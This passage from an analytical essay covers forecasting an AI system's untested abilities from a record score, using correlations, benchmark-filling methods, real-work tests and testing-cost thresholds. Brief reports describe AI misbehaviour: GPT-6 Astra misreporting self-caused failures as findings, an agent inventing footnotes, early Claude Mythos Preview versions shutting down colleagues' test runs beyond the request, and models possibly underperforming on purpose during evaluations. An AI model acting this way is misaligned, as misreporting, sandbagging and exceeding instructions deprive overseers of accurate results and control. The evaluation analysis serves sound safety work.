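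For the system that scored exactly 4 on A, the chance of exceeding 2 on B is 91% in the normal case and 94% with the t copula. The chance of exceeding 4 on B rises more, from 6% to 21%. The chance of scoring below average on B also rises, from about one in 100,000 to 3%, because the shared random number magnifies the difference between the two scores as well as the scores themselves. An evaluator who uses the normal rule may therefore underestimate the chances of both very high and below-average scores on B.

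### Do the tails come apart?

*Why the tails come apart* (2014), a well-known essay on the normal case, observes that the tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but are not the best players. It explains this with an example in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, the essay estimates that about 500 are 3 above. Those 10 are probably near average in conscientiousness, but a few of the 500 will be 2 standard deviations above average in it, and they will end up richer than the 10.

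The argument applies to AI systems if a second skill has many causes besides general ability. The system best at contracts is then likely to be one that has strong general ability and also had good legal training, and it may not be the one with the theorem record. The essay's numerical example needs a correction. In it, a person 4 standard deviations above average on one measure is expected to be 2 above on the other if the R-square is 0.5. That is the right result for a correlation of 0.5, but an R-square of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, so the expected score is 2.8 standard deviations above average.

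A reply, *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, opens with the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who became a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. If about 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people were elite in some field, and success in each field were independent, only about one person should be elite in two fields, but there are about 50 by the essay's count. The essay attributes this to cascades, in which success in one field brings money or fame that helps someone enter the next, and adds that a strong common cause can have the same effect.

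The count of 50 is weaker evidence of tail dependence than it looks, because it is compared with the number expected if the measures were independent. Under a joint normal distribution with a correlation of only 0.3, people in the top 100,000 on one measure would be about 100 times as likely to be in the top 100,000 on another as they would be by chance. That correlation alone is enough to produce the 50. Success in four fields, such as Schwarzenegger's, is harder to explain this way.

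The reply leaves open which pattern fits AI, which depends on where extreme scores come from. If they come from rare advances that improve everything, such as a much better pretraining method, a system with an extreme score on one ability should tend to have extreme scores on others. If they come from rare successes in training one skill, the chance that a system is equally extreme at other skills should fall even faster, as the score rises, than it does under a normal distribution.

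In the second situation, a higher record can even justify a lower estimate of general ability. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) collects results in which people should discount an extreme observation, broadly because its noise has fatter tails than the quantity being measured. Here "noise" includes any gain specific to task A. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1 and the task-specific gain usually has a standard deviation of 0.5, but in one system in 20, intensive training on A raises the latter to 5. A score of 2 implies an expected general ability of 1.5, and a score of 3 implies 1.8, but a score of 4 implies only 0.65, because 4 is so hard to reach by general ability alone that intensive training becomes the more likely explanation.

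### Why ordinary scores can't settle the question

Very few systems score high enough to show what happens in the tail. Zhu's table of 96 model configurations, described earlier, should contain about two that score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on any one test, and probably none more than 3 above. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the other 94, but both columns of the table above have the same correlation, so that estimate can't show which column applies.

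Estimates of tail dependence can mislead even with thousands of observations. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two joint normal distributions, one centred higher than the other, and 2,000 points from a distribution with a tail dependence of 0.64. The mixture's tail dependence is exactly zero, but the two samples looked much the same when plotted and gave nearly equal estimates of tail dependence. A benchmark table that pools old and new models is also a mixture of a lower group and a higher one, so it could easily suggest tail dependence that doesn't exist.

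They also tested six ways of estimating the coefficient on simulated data with no tail dependence. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the average estimates still ranged from 0.12 to 0.36.

Large samples can rule out some copulas. In simulations with 1,250 observations, Malevergne and Sornette could easily tell a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom from a normal one, but could not reliably do so with 20 degrees of freedom. At a correlation of 0.73, a t copula with 20 degrees of freedom still has a tail dependence of about 0.08. AI researchers rarely have 1,250 independent models. Even if they did, a good fit in the observed range would not prove that the same formula holds beyond it.

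A single t copula may also be too simple for AI, because it applies the same shock to every ability. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) describes a grouped version that allows more varied patterns. For instance, mathematics and coding could share one source of extreme scores while legal work had another.

An evaluator can do the calculation with both the normal and t versions. If the decision depends on B exceeding 2, the choice between them hardly matters. If it depends on B being as exceptional as A, the evaluator should give the range from 6% to 21% and test B directly if possible.

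### When the inputs are wrong

Uncertainty about the correlation matters most for extreme scores, because the rule multiplies any error in r by x, the score on A. If r could be 0.63 or 0.83 instead of 0.73, the forecast for a system that scores 1 on A changes by only 0.1, but the forecast for a system that scores 4 changes by 0.4. For the system that scores 4, the chance that B exceeds 2 is 75% if r is 0.63 and 99% if r is 0.83. If those two values are equally likely, the overall chance is 87%, which is lower than the 91% given by r = 0.73.

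Bias in r can cause larger errors. In the earlier example, adjusting for release date reduced a correlation of 0.79 to 0.59. If r is 0.59 and the score is still 4 standard deviations above what the release date predicts, the chance that B exceeds 2 is 67%.

A system unlike any in the reference class causes a more serious problem, because every part of the calculation comes from that class. The starting estimate of 2.3% assumes that the system is as able to attempt task B as the systems in the class are. For a Go program asked to review contracts, the right figure is zero. A language model trained almost entirely on proofs might manage to attempt the contracts, but its average score would probably be well below that of general models. Setting r to 0 would not fix this, since the forecast would then be the general models' average. The evaluator needs a separate starting estimate for such a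 system, with a wide margin of error.

Switching to a non-linear scale can alone change the answer just as much. In the earlier comparison with four other models, GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score was 2.1 standard deviations above average in percentages and 4.5 in log-odds. With a correlation of 0.73, the basic rule gives a 25% chance that another ability is more than 2 standard deviations above average if we use percentages, and a 97% chance if we use log-odds.

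The choice of measurement scale matters less for ordinary systems than for the leading one, because it determines how far ahead the leader is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlate about 0.97 with their rank order on it.

An evaluator could use ranks instead of the original scores. The best of 100 systems then gets a standardised score of about 2.5, however large its lead, and the basic rule gives a 40% chance that B exceeds 2. A table of 100 systems is too small to show that a result is a one-in-31,600 event, so a score of "4 standard deviations" always relies on an assumption about the shape of the scale. An evaluator who gets 40% from ranks and 91% from the original scores should report both.

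### Revising the forecast for the whole field

The calculation so far concerns the system that set the record. A narrow result can also be good evidence for a forecast of the whole field, which covers systems that nobody has built yet. If heavy training on one task produced the record, estimates of the system's other abilities should rise only a little. But the record shows that such training can produce superhuman performance, and developers may be able to use it on other tasks.

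AlphaGo's victory at Go was a reason to expect that a similar method could produce a strong chess program, but not that AlphaGo itself could play chess. The strength of that reason depended on whether the method relied on something peculiar to Go. A blog post in Communications of the ACM argued that one component, which evaluates positions by playing out random continuations, was known to work unusually well in Go, so it was unclear whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to other board games. AlphaZero later showed that the method did extend, with changes and new training for each game.

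An evaluator forecasting progress across the field should ask what the method behind the result requires. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, requires tasks that software can check. If this method produced a record in theorem proving, the record is strong evidence about how future systems will perform on other such tasks, and weaker evidence about how they will perform on contract review.

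The size of the revision also depends on how surprising the result was. Someone who accepts the argument of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* should expect superhuman mathematics fairly soon whether broad automation is near or far. Suppose the chance of a superhuman result in mathematics by now was 80% if broad automation is near and 60% if it is far. A forecaster who considered the two equally likely would then raise the probability that broad automation is near only from 50% to 57%.

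Several surprises in a row justify a larger revision. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster explains why they changed their view of AI software engineering (SWE) ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above the forecaster's expectations, but this alone was little reason to update, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations that already took Opus 4.5 into account.

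Bayes' rule shows why repeated jumps justify a larger revision than a single jump. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress is faster than assumed, and that a large jump is twice as likely if progress is faster. One jump raises the 20% to 33%, and three independent jumps raise it to 67%. Successive models from one company share methods and data, so jumps by three of them provide less evidence than three independent jumps.

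Forecasters who disagreed beforehand should also respond differently to the same result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not update much on one benchmark where models scored lower than they had expected. But people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 had tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. A low score therefore gives the first group more reason to move their forecasts later, and a record score that only the first group predicted gives the second group more reason to move theirs earlier.

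## Choosing which other abilities to test

A forecast for an untested ability is mostly useful for deciding what to test next. Evaluators can't test every ability, because long tasks cost money to run and open-ended work needs expert markers. They need some tests that show whether the system improved in general or only at the task where it got the superhuman result, and some that directly measure the abilities a decision depends on, since one test doesn't always do both.

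### Separating general improvement from a narrow peak

In the earlier example, a system scored 4 standard deviations above average on task A after heavy training on it, and the evaluator put the chance of general improvement at 20%. Another test can change that estimate only if the evaluator would forecast different results on it under general improvement than under narrow training.

Suppose task A was theorem proving and the system scores 3 on the next test. If the system improved generally, we would expect it to score about 2.92, give or take 0.68, on any test that correlates 0.73 with theorem proving. If it was trained narrowly, we would expect an average score on contracts, but the training would probably help with other mathematics, so we'll assume a forecast of 2.5 for other mathematics, with the same margin.

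| Next test | Forecast under general improvement | Forecast under narrow training | Chance of general improvement after a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another mathematics test | 2.92 | 2.5 | 24% |
| Contract review | 2.92 | 0 | 97% |
| An ability unrelated to theorems | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Another mathematics test is nearly useless, because the system should do well on it whether or not its improvement is general. On contracts, a score of 3 is about 130 times as likely if the improvement is general as if it is not. A poor score of 0.5 on contracts would cut the chance of general improvement from 20% to less than 0.1%.

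The contract result is this strong as evidence only if the developer did not train the system for contract work. If it did, the system may just be very good in two narrow areas. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by consulting the developer's account of the training and by using tasks that are hard to train for, such as ones they write after the model's release.

Testing an ability unrelated to theorems can't separate the two explanations, but it may be the most important kind to test directly. If an ability has a correlation of 0.9 with the record-setting ability, its forecast already has a margin of only 0.44 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.3, the margin is 0.95, almost as wide as if the system had set no record, so a direct test removes much more uncertainty.

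Many abilities are hard to predict but don't matter. A law firm should test contract review before poetry. A regulator may first test whether the system can attack computer networks, even if it expects the system to do poorly, because missing a dangerous ability can do so much harm.

### Filling in the missing scores

An evaluator can save money by skipping tests whose results are easy to predict. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of all model-benchmark pairs. They built a tool, BenchPress, that predicts the missing scores.

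BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds and standardises them within each benchmark. It then predicts each missing score as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets are how far the model's average and the benchmark's average are from the overall average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. BenchPress fits all four to the known scores, with a penalty on large values, and converts the result back to a percentage.

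Suppose models' log-odds on a benchmark average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new model is usually 1.2 standard deviations above average. Its offset alone predicts log-odds of 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, or 80%. If its u values are 0.5 and 0.8 and the benchmark's v values are 0.3 and −0.5, the correction is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25, which lowers the prediction to 76%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number gave the lowest error when they hid known scores and predicted them. When they analysed the completed table, the main factor was general capability. The other separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research, though it may partly reflect the age of the tests, since the coding side includes several older ones.

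A record mathematics score could come from a generally strong model or from a moderately strong one that leans toward mathematics, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A test from the opposite end of the second factor, such as coding or long documents, distinguishes these cases better than another mathematics test would.

### How much a few known scores help

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models, treating each as newly released. For each one, they fitted the method only to models released earlier, revealed a few of its scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

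Part of that fall is automatic, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The models in the table have 31 known scores on average. For a model with 31, the median error is the 16th smallest. Revealing ten scores sets ten of those errors to zero, so the median becomes the sixth smallest of the other 21.

If errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict followed one half of a bell curve and never improved after the first known score, the reported median error would still fall to about 7.6 points with five known scores and 4.9 with ten. If the errors followed the same curve but could improve, the typical error on those predicted scores would be about 9.6 points with one known score, 6.1 with five and 5.0 with ten. Most of the real benefit therefore comes from the first few extra tests.

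An evaluator who has only a record score is in the worst of these positions, and is probably worse off than the experiment suggests, because the experiment's single known score was chosen at random, while a record is the score on which the system is most likely to be unusual.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the other scores in the table. They found GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The median error was 3.93 points, again counting the errors on known scores as zero. A cheaper set of five gave a median error of 4.55 points. They chose both sets and measured the errors using the same table, so predictions for a new model would probably be less accurate.

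Benchmarks chosen because their scores tend to rise and fall with scores on other benchmarks are a good way to establish a system's general level without relying on the superhuman result. Because of this selection, they are poor at finding abilities that are unexpectedly strong or weak.

### When the predictions fail

The error varied about fortyfold between models. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models, or no strong correlation with any other benchmark. They were also worse for weaker models, models without reasoning training, models with few known scores, and models with no close match in the table. Fitting the method only to old models made predictions for new ones worse.

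Some of these conditions favour a record-holder, which is usually a strong reasoning model. But an evaluator most wants to know whether a system's other abilities are ordinary when its profile is unusual, and such a system has no close match.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted benchmark scores without using other benchmarks in the same category, they detected no loss of accuracy. They could do this for only 43 benchmarks, so they may have missed a small effect. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a score on a coding test is predictable just because the system has taken other coding tests.

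BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each prediction is by checking these conditions and comparing the results of several prediction methods, treating disagreement between them as a warning. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions it rated safest, compared with about 4.6 for all predictions. The evaluator can skip the tests in the safest group and spend the money on the others.

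All of these error figures come from published scores. Scores are not missing at random, so the missing ones would probably contain more surprises than the published ones. BenchPress can't predict an ability that no benchmark covers.

### What a language model's estimate adds

Language models can use information about AI systems that isn't in a table of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and had it predict a hidden score. Its median error was 3.50 points when it saw real names, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. The error rose to 4.70 with anonymous labels, so the advantage came from the names.

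Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, measured how much such knowledge improves a two-factor forecast. They predicted each system's accuracy on a benchmark from two general factors, fitted to its scores on other benchmarks. They then added an estimate from Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen a description of the system and a few sample questions but none of the system's results on that benchmark. Adding the estimate reduced the squared error by 42% (90% interval 29% to 52%) across 383 combinations of system and benchmark.

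A 42% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 24%. The comparison also favors Claude because the two-factor forecast was weak, explaining only 22% of the differences between systems on this sparse data. Claude would probably add less to a forecast based on a fuller table.

Nearly all of Claude's extra information came from the system's name. Given two systems, Claude picked the one with the higher score 81.7% of the time from their names alone and 82.0% of the time with the full description. A simple regression on the developer, the release date and features of the name, such as the parameter count and words like "mini", was right 74.4% of the time. The gap of about seven points could come from remembered test results, from reviews, or from knowledge of what each developer trains for. Only knowledge of what developers train for would help with an ability that nobody has tested.

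Results from after Claude's training cutoff suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on memory. On eight benchmarks released later, Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than a ranking by release date, a difference within the margin of error. For 44 systems released later, it beat release date by 8 points, but mainly because it ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above those of other developers. It beat the simple regression by only 3 points, also within the margin of error. Using published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering of the new systems, with 83% of pairs correct.

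A language model's estimate is least reliable for a system that has just set a record. If the model can search the web, its estimate for contracts may already reflect news of the theorem record, so the evaluator risks counting that record twice. The evaluator could ask for one estimate with the news and one without.

Shan and colleagues also found that Claude was much better at judging how strong systems are than how hard questions are. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. Claude can suggest which of two systems is stronger, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it to pick the hardest tasks for a new test.

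### Drawing a profile of abilities

Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a way to identify which abilities a benchmark requires, which a forecast of benchmark scores doesn't show. The method rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Comparing the model's scores with a new task's demands gives a forecast of its performance on that task.

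Suppose theorem proving requires level 5 in logic and quantitative reasoning but only level 1 in social understanding, while contract negotiation requires level 3 in logic and level 4 in social understanding. A superhuman result in theorem proving is evidence that the system has the logic needed for negotiation, but not that it has the social understanding, so the evaluator should look for a test of that.

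For models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, the method predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy, including on unfamiliar tasks. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed, because if a model gets 80% of tasks right, always predicting success is 80% accurate. Microsoft also reports that the method beat traditional ones, which is more useful to know than the accuracy figure. A superhuman system is harder to assess this way, because if it solves most tasks at level 5, the point where it would succeed half the time lies beyond the tasks anyone has rated.

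The ratings also show that a benchmark's name can be misleading. A test of logical reasoning may depend heavily on specialist knowledge, and the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. An evaluator who chooses tests by name may measure the skill behind the superhuman result again.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead draws its tests from a leading theory of human cognition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten domains, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with all 10 points in mathematics and none in storing long-term memories. That model is now old, but its result is a clear example of decoupling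 that more mathematics tests would not have revealed.

A 2026 four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index replaces the single capability number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It derives these categories from the scores themselves. It places leading models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single number can't show.

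The four axes depend partly on the analysts' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Leading models have no scores on the benchmarks that most purely define the question-answering axis, so their positions on it are mostly assumed.

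### Measuring how jagged a system is

Several proposals use a single number to measure how uneven a system's abilities are. Morris and colleagues use a scale based on human standard deviations. On this scale, the gap between mathematics and puzzle scores was 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, so by this measure the newer model was more even on those two tests.

Another approach changes how the scores are averaged. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so scores of 100, 70 and 10 average 60, the same as three scores of 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives 41 for the uneven system and 60 for the even one. Fares Fourati (2025) proposed a measure that combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to ones that depend mostly on the weakest domain. It lowers GPT-5's score on the ten human domains from 57%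 to about 24%.

That drop depends heavily on how the domains are defined. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories but 4 out of 10 for retrieving them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory as one domain, no domain would have scored zero, and the penalty would have been smaller. A jaggedness score also doesn't show which ability is weak. It is most useful as a warning that forecasts for a new model need wider margins if earlier models from the same developer were very uneven.

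### Whether human categories fit

Psychologists derived the ten domains from how people's scores vary, and AI systems' scores may vary differently. In people, storing and retrieving memories are parts of a single system, but a language model can retrieve facts from its training without being able to store anything new. People differ meaningfully in speed, but a model's speed depends largely on how much hardware the provider assigns to it.

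Human ideas of difficulty can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes one researcher's attempt to hand over three tasks to AI. The AI did worst at moving a finished article from a document to two websites, which is tedious but easy for a person. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another invented the footnotes. An evaluator who had tested only what people find hard would have missed these failures, though models have improved greatly since February 2026.

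The objection applies most strongly to predictions based on human categories. The fact that two skills belong to the same human domain is not, by itself, a reason to expect a model with one skill to have the other. Human categories are still useful as a checklist because most jobs that AI might take over were designed for people, and any domain on the list without test results is a gap in the evidence. The evaluator can use the checklist to choose tests and base forecasts on how abilities correlate across AI systems.

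### Testing real work

Even a well-chosen set of benchmarks leaves out much of what people do at work. Epoch AI compares benchmarking to searching under a streetlight, because benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically and so favour tidy tasks with clear answers. By early 2026, models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of job tasks, but the economic effects were still muted. The proposed remedy is to give the AI an organisation's real work and judge the output as the organisation would judge an employee's.

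Epoch AI then did this on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the marking criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

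A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work. The points a model misses may also be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models. The models given these tasks were generally better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

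The next round, in November, shows how much an index can leave out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

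An evaluator who relied on the index would have forecast equal scores for the two models. To judge the 17-point gap, suppose a model's score on any one task typically lands 20 points away from its true average for this kind of work. Over 11 such tasks, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of 20 × √2 / √11, or about 8.5 points. A gap of at least 17 points would then arise by chance about one time in 20. The gap probably reflects a real difference, but that difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 points.

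The October results would not have predicted the gap either, because the previous versions of the two models had tied at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in one update while OpenAI's gained none. Past results on the same tasks are usually better evidence than an index, but they go out of date with each new version.

The gap also applies only to work like Epoch's. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which takes its tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. Both rankings could be right, since they cover different work. A chip designer should give more weight to GDPx, and a research organisation to Epoch's tests.

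Results on real work also depend on how success is defined. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects on which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test began. By a similar all-or-nothing standard, every model in Epoch's November round would have scored zero. Partial marks are better for tracking progress, but an all-or-nothing score is closer to what an employer needs to know.

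Tests like these are expensive because people have to mark them. Using a language model instead would save money, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An evaluator who wants to automate part of the marking should first have people grade a sample without knowing which pieces came from an AI, then check whether the automatic marks match theirs.

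## Deciding what to do when errors have unequal costs

The same probability can be high enough to justify one action and far too low to justify another. In the earlier calculation, a system that set a record on task A without special training had a 90% chance of scoring more than 2 standard deviations above average on task B. Suppose B is contract review, and a company is thinking of no longer having a lawyer check the system's work. The company gains 1 unit (say, $1 million) if the system really is that good and loses 19 if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is, dropping the lawyer pays only when

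p × 1 > (1 − p) × 19

which means p must exceed 95%. At 90%, the company would lose 1 unit on average. The record raised the estimate from 2.3% to 90%, and the company should still keep the lawyer.

If B is the ability to attack computer networks, a rise from 2.3% to 5% can be enough to justify paying for a direct test.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a dangerous ability would cause 60 units of harm if nobody noticed it, and that precautions costing 10 units, such as restricting who can use the system, would prevent the harm. Finding the ability then avoids a net loss of 50. If a test always gives the right answer, the evaluator should run it when

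probability of the ability × loss avoided > cost of the test

If the loss would be 50 units and a test that prevents it uses 2, the test breaks even when the probability of the loss is 2 / 50 = 4%. At 2.3%, the test would save 1.15 units on average, less than it uses. At 5%, it would save 2.5.

Testing is also less useful when the ability is very likely, because the evaluator will probably end up taking the precautions anyway. With these numbers, taking precautions immediately has a lower expected loss than testing first once the probability passes 80%. And the test is worth nothing at any probability if the developer would release the system unchanged whatever the result.

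Real tests make mistakes. If a test detects a share s of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the break-even probability becomes

(test cost + f × precaution cost) / (s × loss avoided + f × precaution cost)

The table applies this to the same example.

| Test | Worth running above | Take precautions without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4% | 80% |
| Flags 10% of safe systems | 5.9% | 78% |
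| Misses 20% of dangerous systems | 5% | 40% |
| Makes both errors | 7.3% | 37% |

False alarms mainly raise the lower limit, because most systems near it are safe, while missed dangers mainly lower the upper limit, because a test that misses one dangerous system in five is a poor substitute for precautions when danger is likely.

A clean result from an imperfect test also leaves some risk. If the risk was 20% beforehand, passing the test that can err in both directions reduces it to 5.3%. That still justifies spending 2 units on a second test if it is close to perfect.

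### Poor results on neighbouring tasks

Whether an evaluator can skip the test because the system did badly on similar tasks depends partly on how strongly those tasks correlate with the ability being tested. Suppose a system scores 1 standard deviation below average on a similar task, and the ability becomes dangerous at 2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.73, the chance of a dangerous level falls from 2.3% to about one in 31,000. If it is only 0.3, the chance falls to 0.8%. At 0.8%, a perfect test would still be worth running if the loss were 500 units instead of 50.

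A low score can also understate what the system can do. The testers may have given it too little time, a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high score earned fairly, which proves that the system can do the task.

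An AI system can also be much better at one of two skills that people consider closely related. Hacking requires finding a flaw in software and then exploiting it by turning it into a working attack. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them without help. An evaluator who had tested only exploitation would have badly underestimated its ability to find flaws.

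### Claude Mythos Preview

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do both. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software, but did not release it to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it often produced working attacks on a test where Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed. They write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this, and attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

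That is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the gains Anthropic can identify to advances by human researchers, but the details are confidential. A model "not explicitly trained" for a task may also have had heavy training on closely related work. Exploiting a flaw is a coding task, and software can check whether the exploit succeeded, so training on other coding tasks with automatic rewards might well improve this ability.

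If the account is right, an evaluator can take only limited reassurance from a developer's statement that it never worked on a dangerous ability. Lack of training is a reason to keep the estimate low when abilities are separate, but hacking shares so much with ordinary programming that training a system to program can also make it better at hacking.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests.

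The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast.

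A seven-month lead is statistically modest, but this one mattered because exploitation went from almost never working to often working, and the potential harm was large. An evaluator who considered only how surprising the score was could have missed the reason to restrict the model.

The model's abilities were uneven even within hacking. Anthropic reports that an early version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The same version failed a simulated attack on an industrial system and found no new way out of a properly secured test environment. The testers treated these results as lower bounds because performance was still rising when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process. In biology, the model was good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible new plans from infeasible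 ones.

The record also did not justify leaving the model to do research unsupervised. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but only one of 18 people in a separate survey thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. One user asked it twice to check the facts in a tutorial and still found errors. On another task, it made the best-of-many error described earlier when it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

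After seeing signs during training that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. The model passed. Early versions later took reckless actions during internal use, such as shutting down colleagues' test runs along with the one a researcher had asked them to stop. Anthropic says it did not know the extent of this risk when it first deployed the model internally, because its automated tests were poor at reproducing long sessions on networked computers. The review was a sensible test to run, but considerable risk remained after the model passed it.

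### What triggers further tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that bear on whether a jump in one domain should automatically lead to tests in others. The frameworks mainly tie testing to general capability or to the release of a new model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required a full assessment of a model if its results on automated tests in risky domains improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, and a designated officer could order one at any time. Otherwise the policy required no further testing, so a record in pure mathematics would not have triggered an assessment automatically. The full assessment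 covered all the relevant danger thresholds, so progress in one risky domain could lead to tests in another.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 replaces the number with a judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed for weapons, misalignment or automated research. The duty to publish this analysis does not itself require new tests in every domain. The policy's table of danger thresholds has no entry for hacking, and Anthropic says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

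OpenAI has less need for a trigger because its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits it to measuring biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities at every deployment the framework covers. The framework also links domains. If a model reaches a High or Critical level in any one of the three, a listed response is to require a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own against its developer's intentions.

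The break-even rule helps explain why a developer might test some abilities every time. If missing an ability would cost 5,000 units and the test costs 2, the break-even probability is 0.04%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, so testing on a fixed schedule makes more sense than recalculating for each model. OpenAI and Anthropic apply similar reasoning to thresholds. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic (2026) says that ruling out one of its research thresholds had become so difficult that it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

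### For and against a cross-domain trigger

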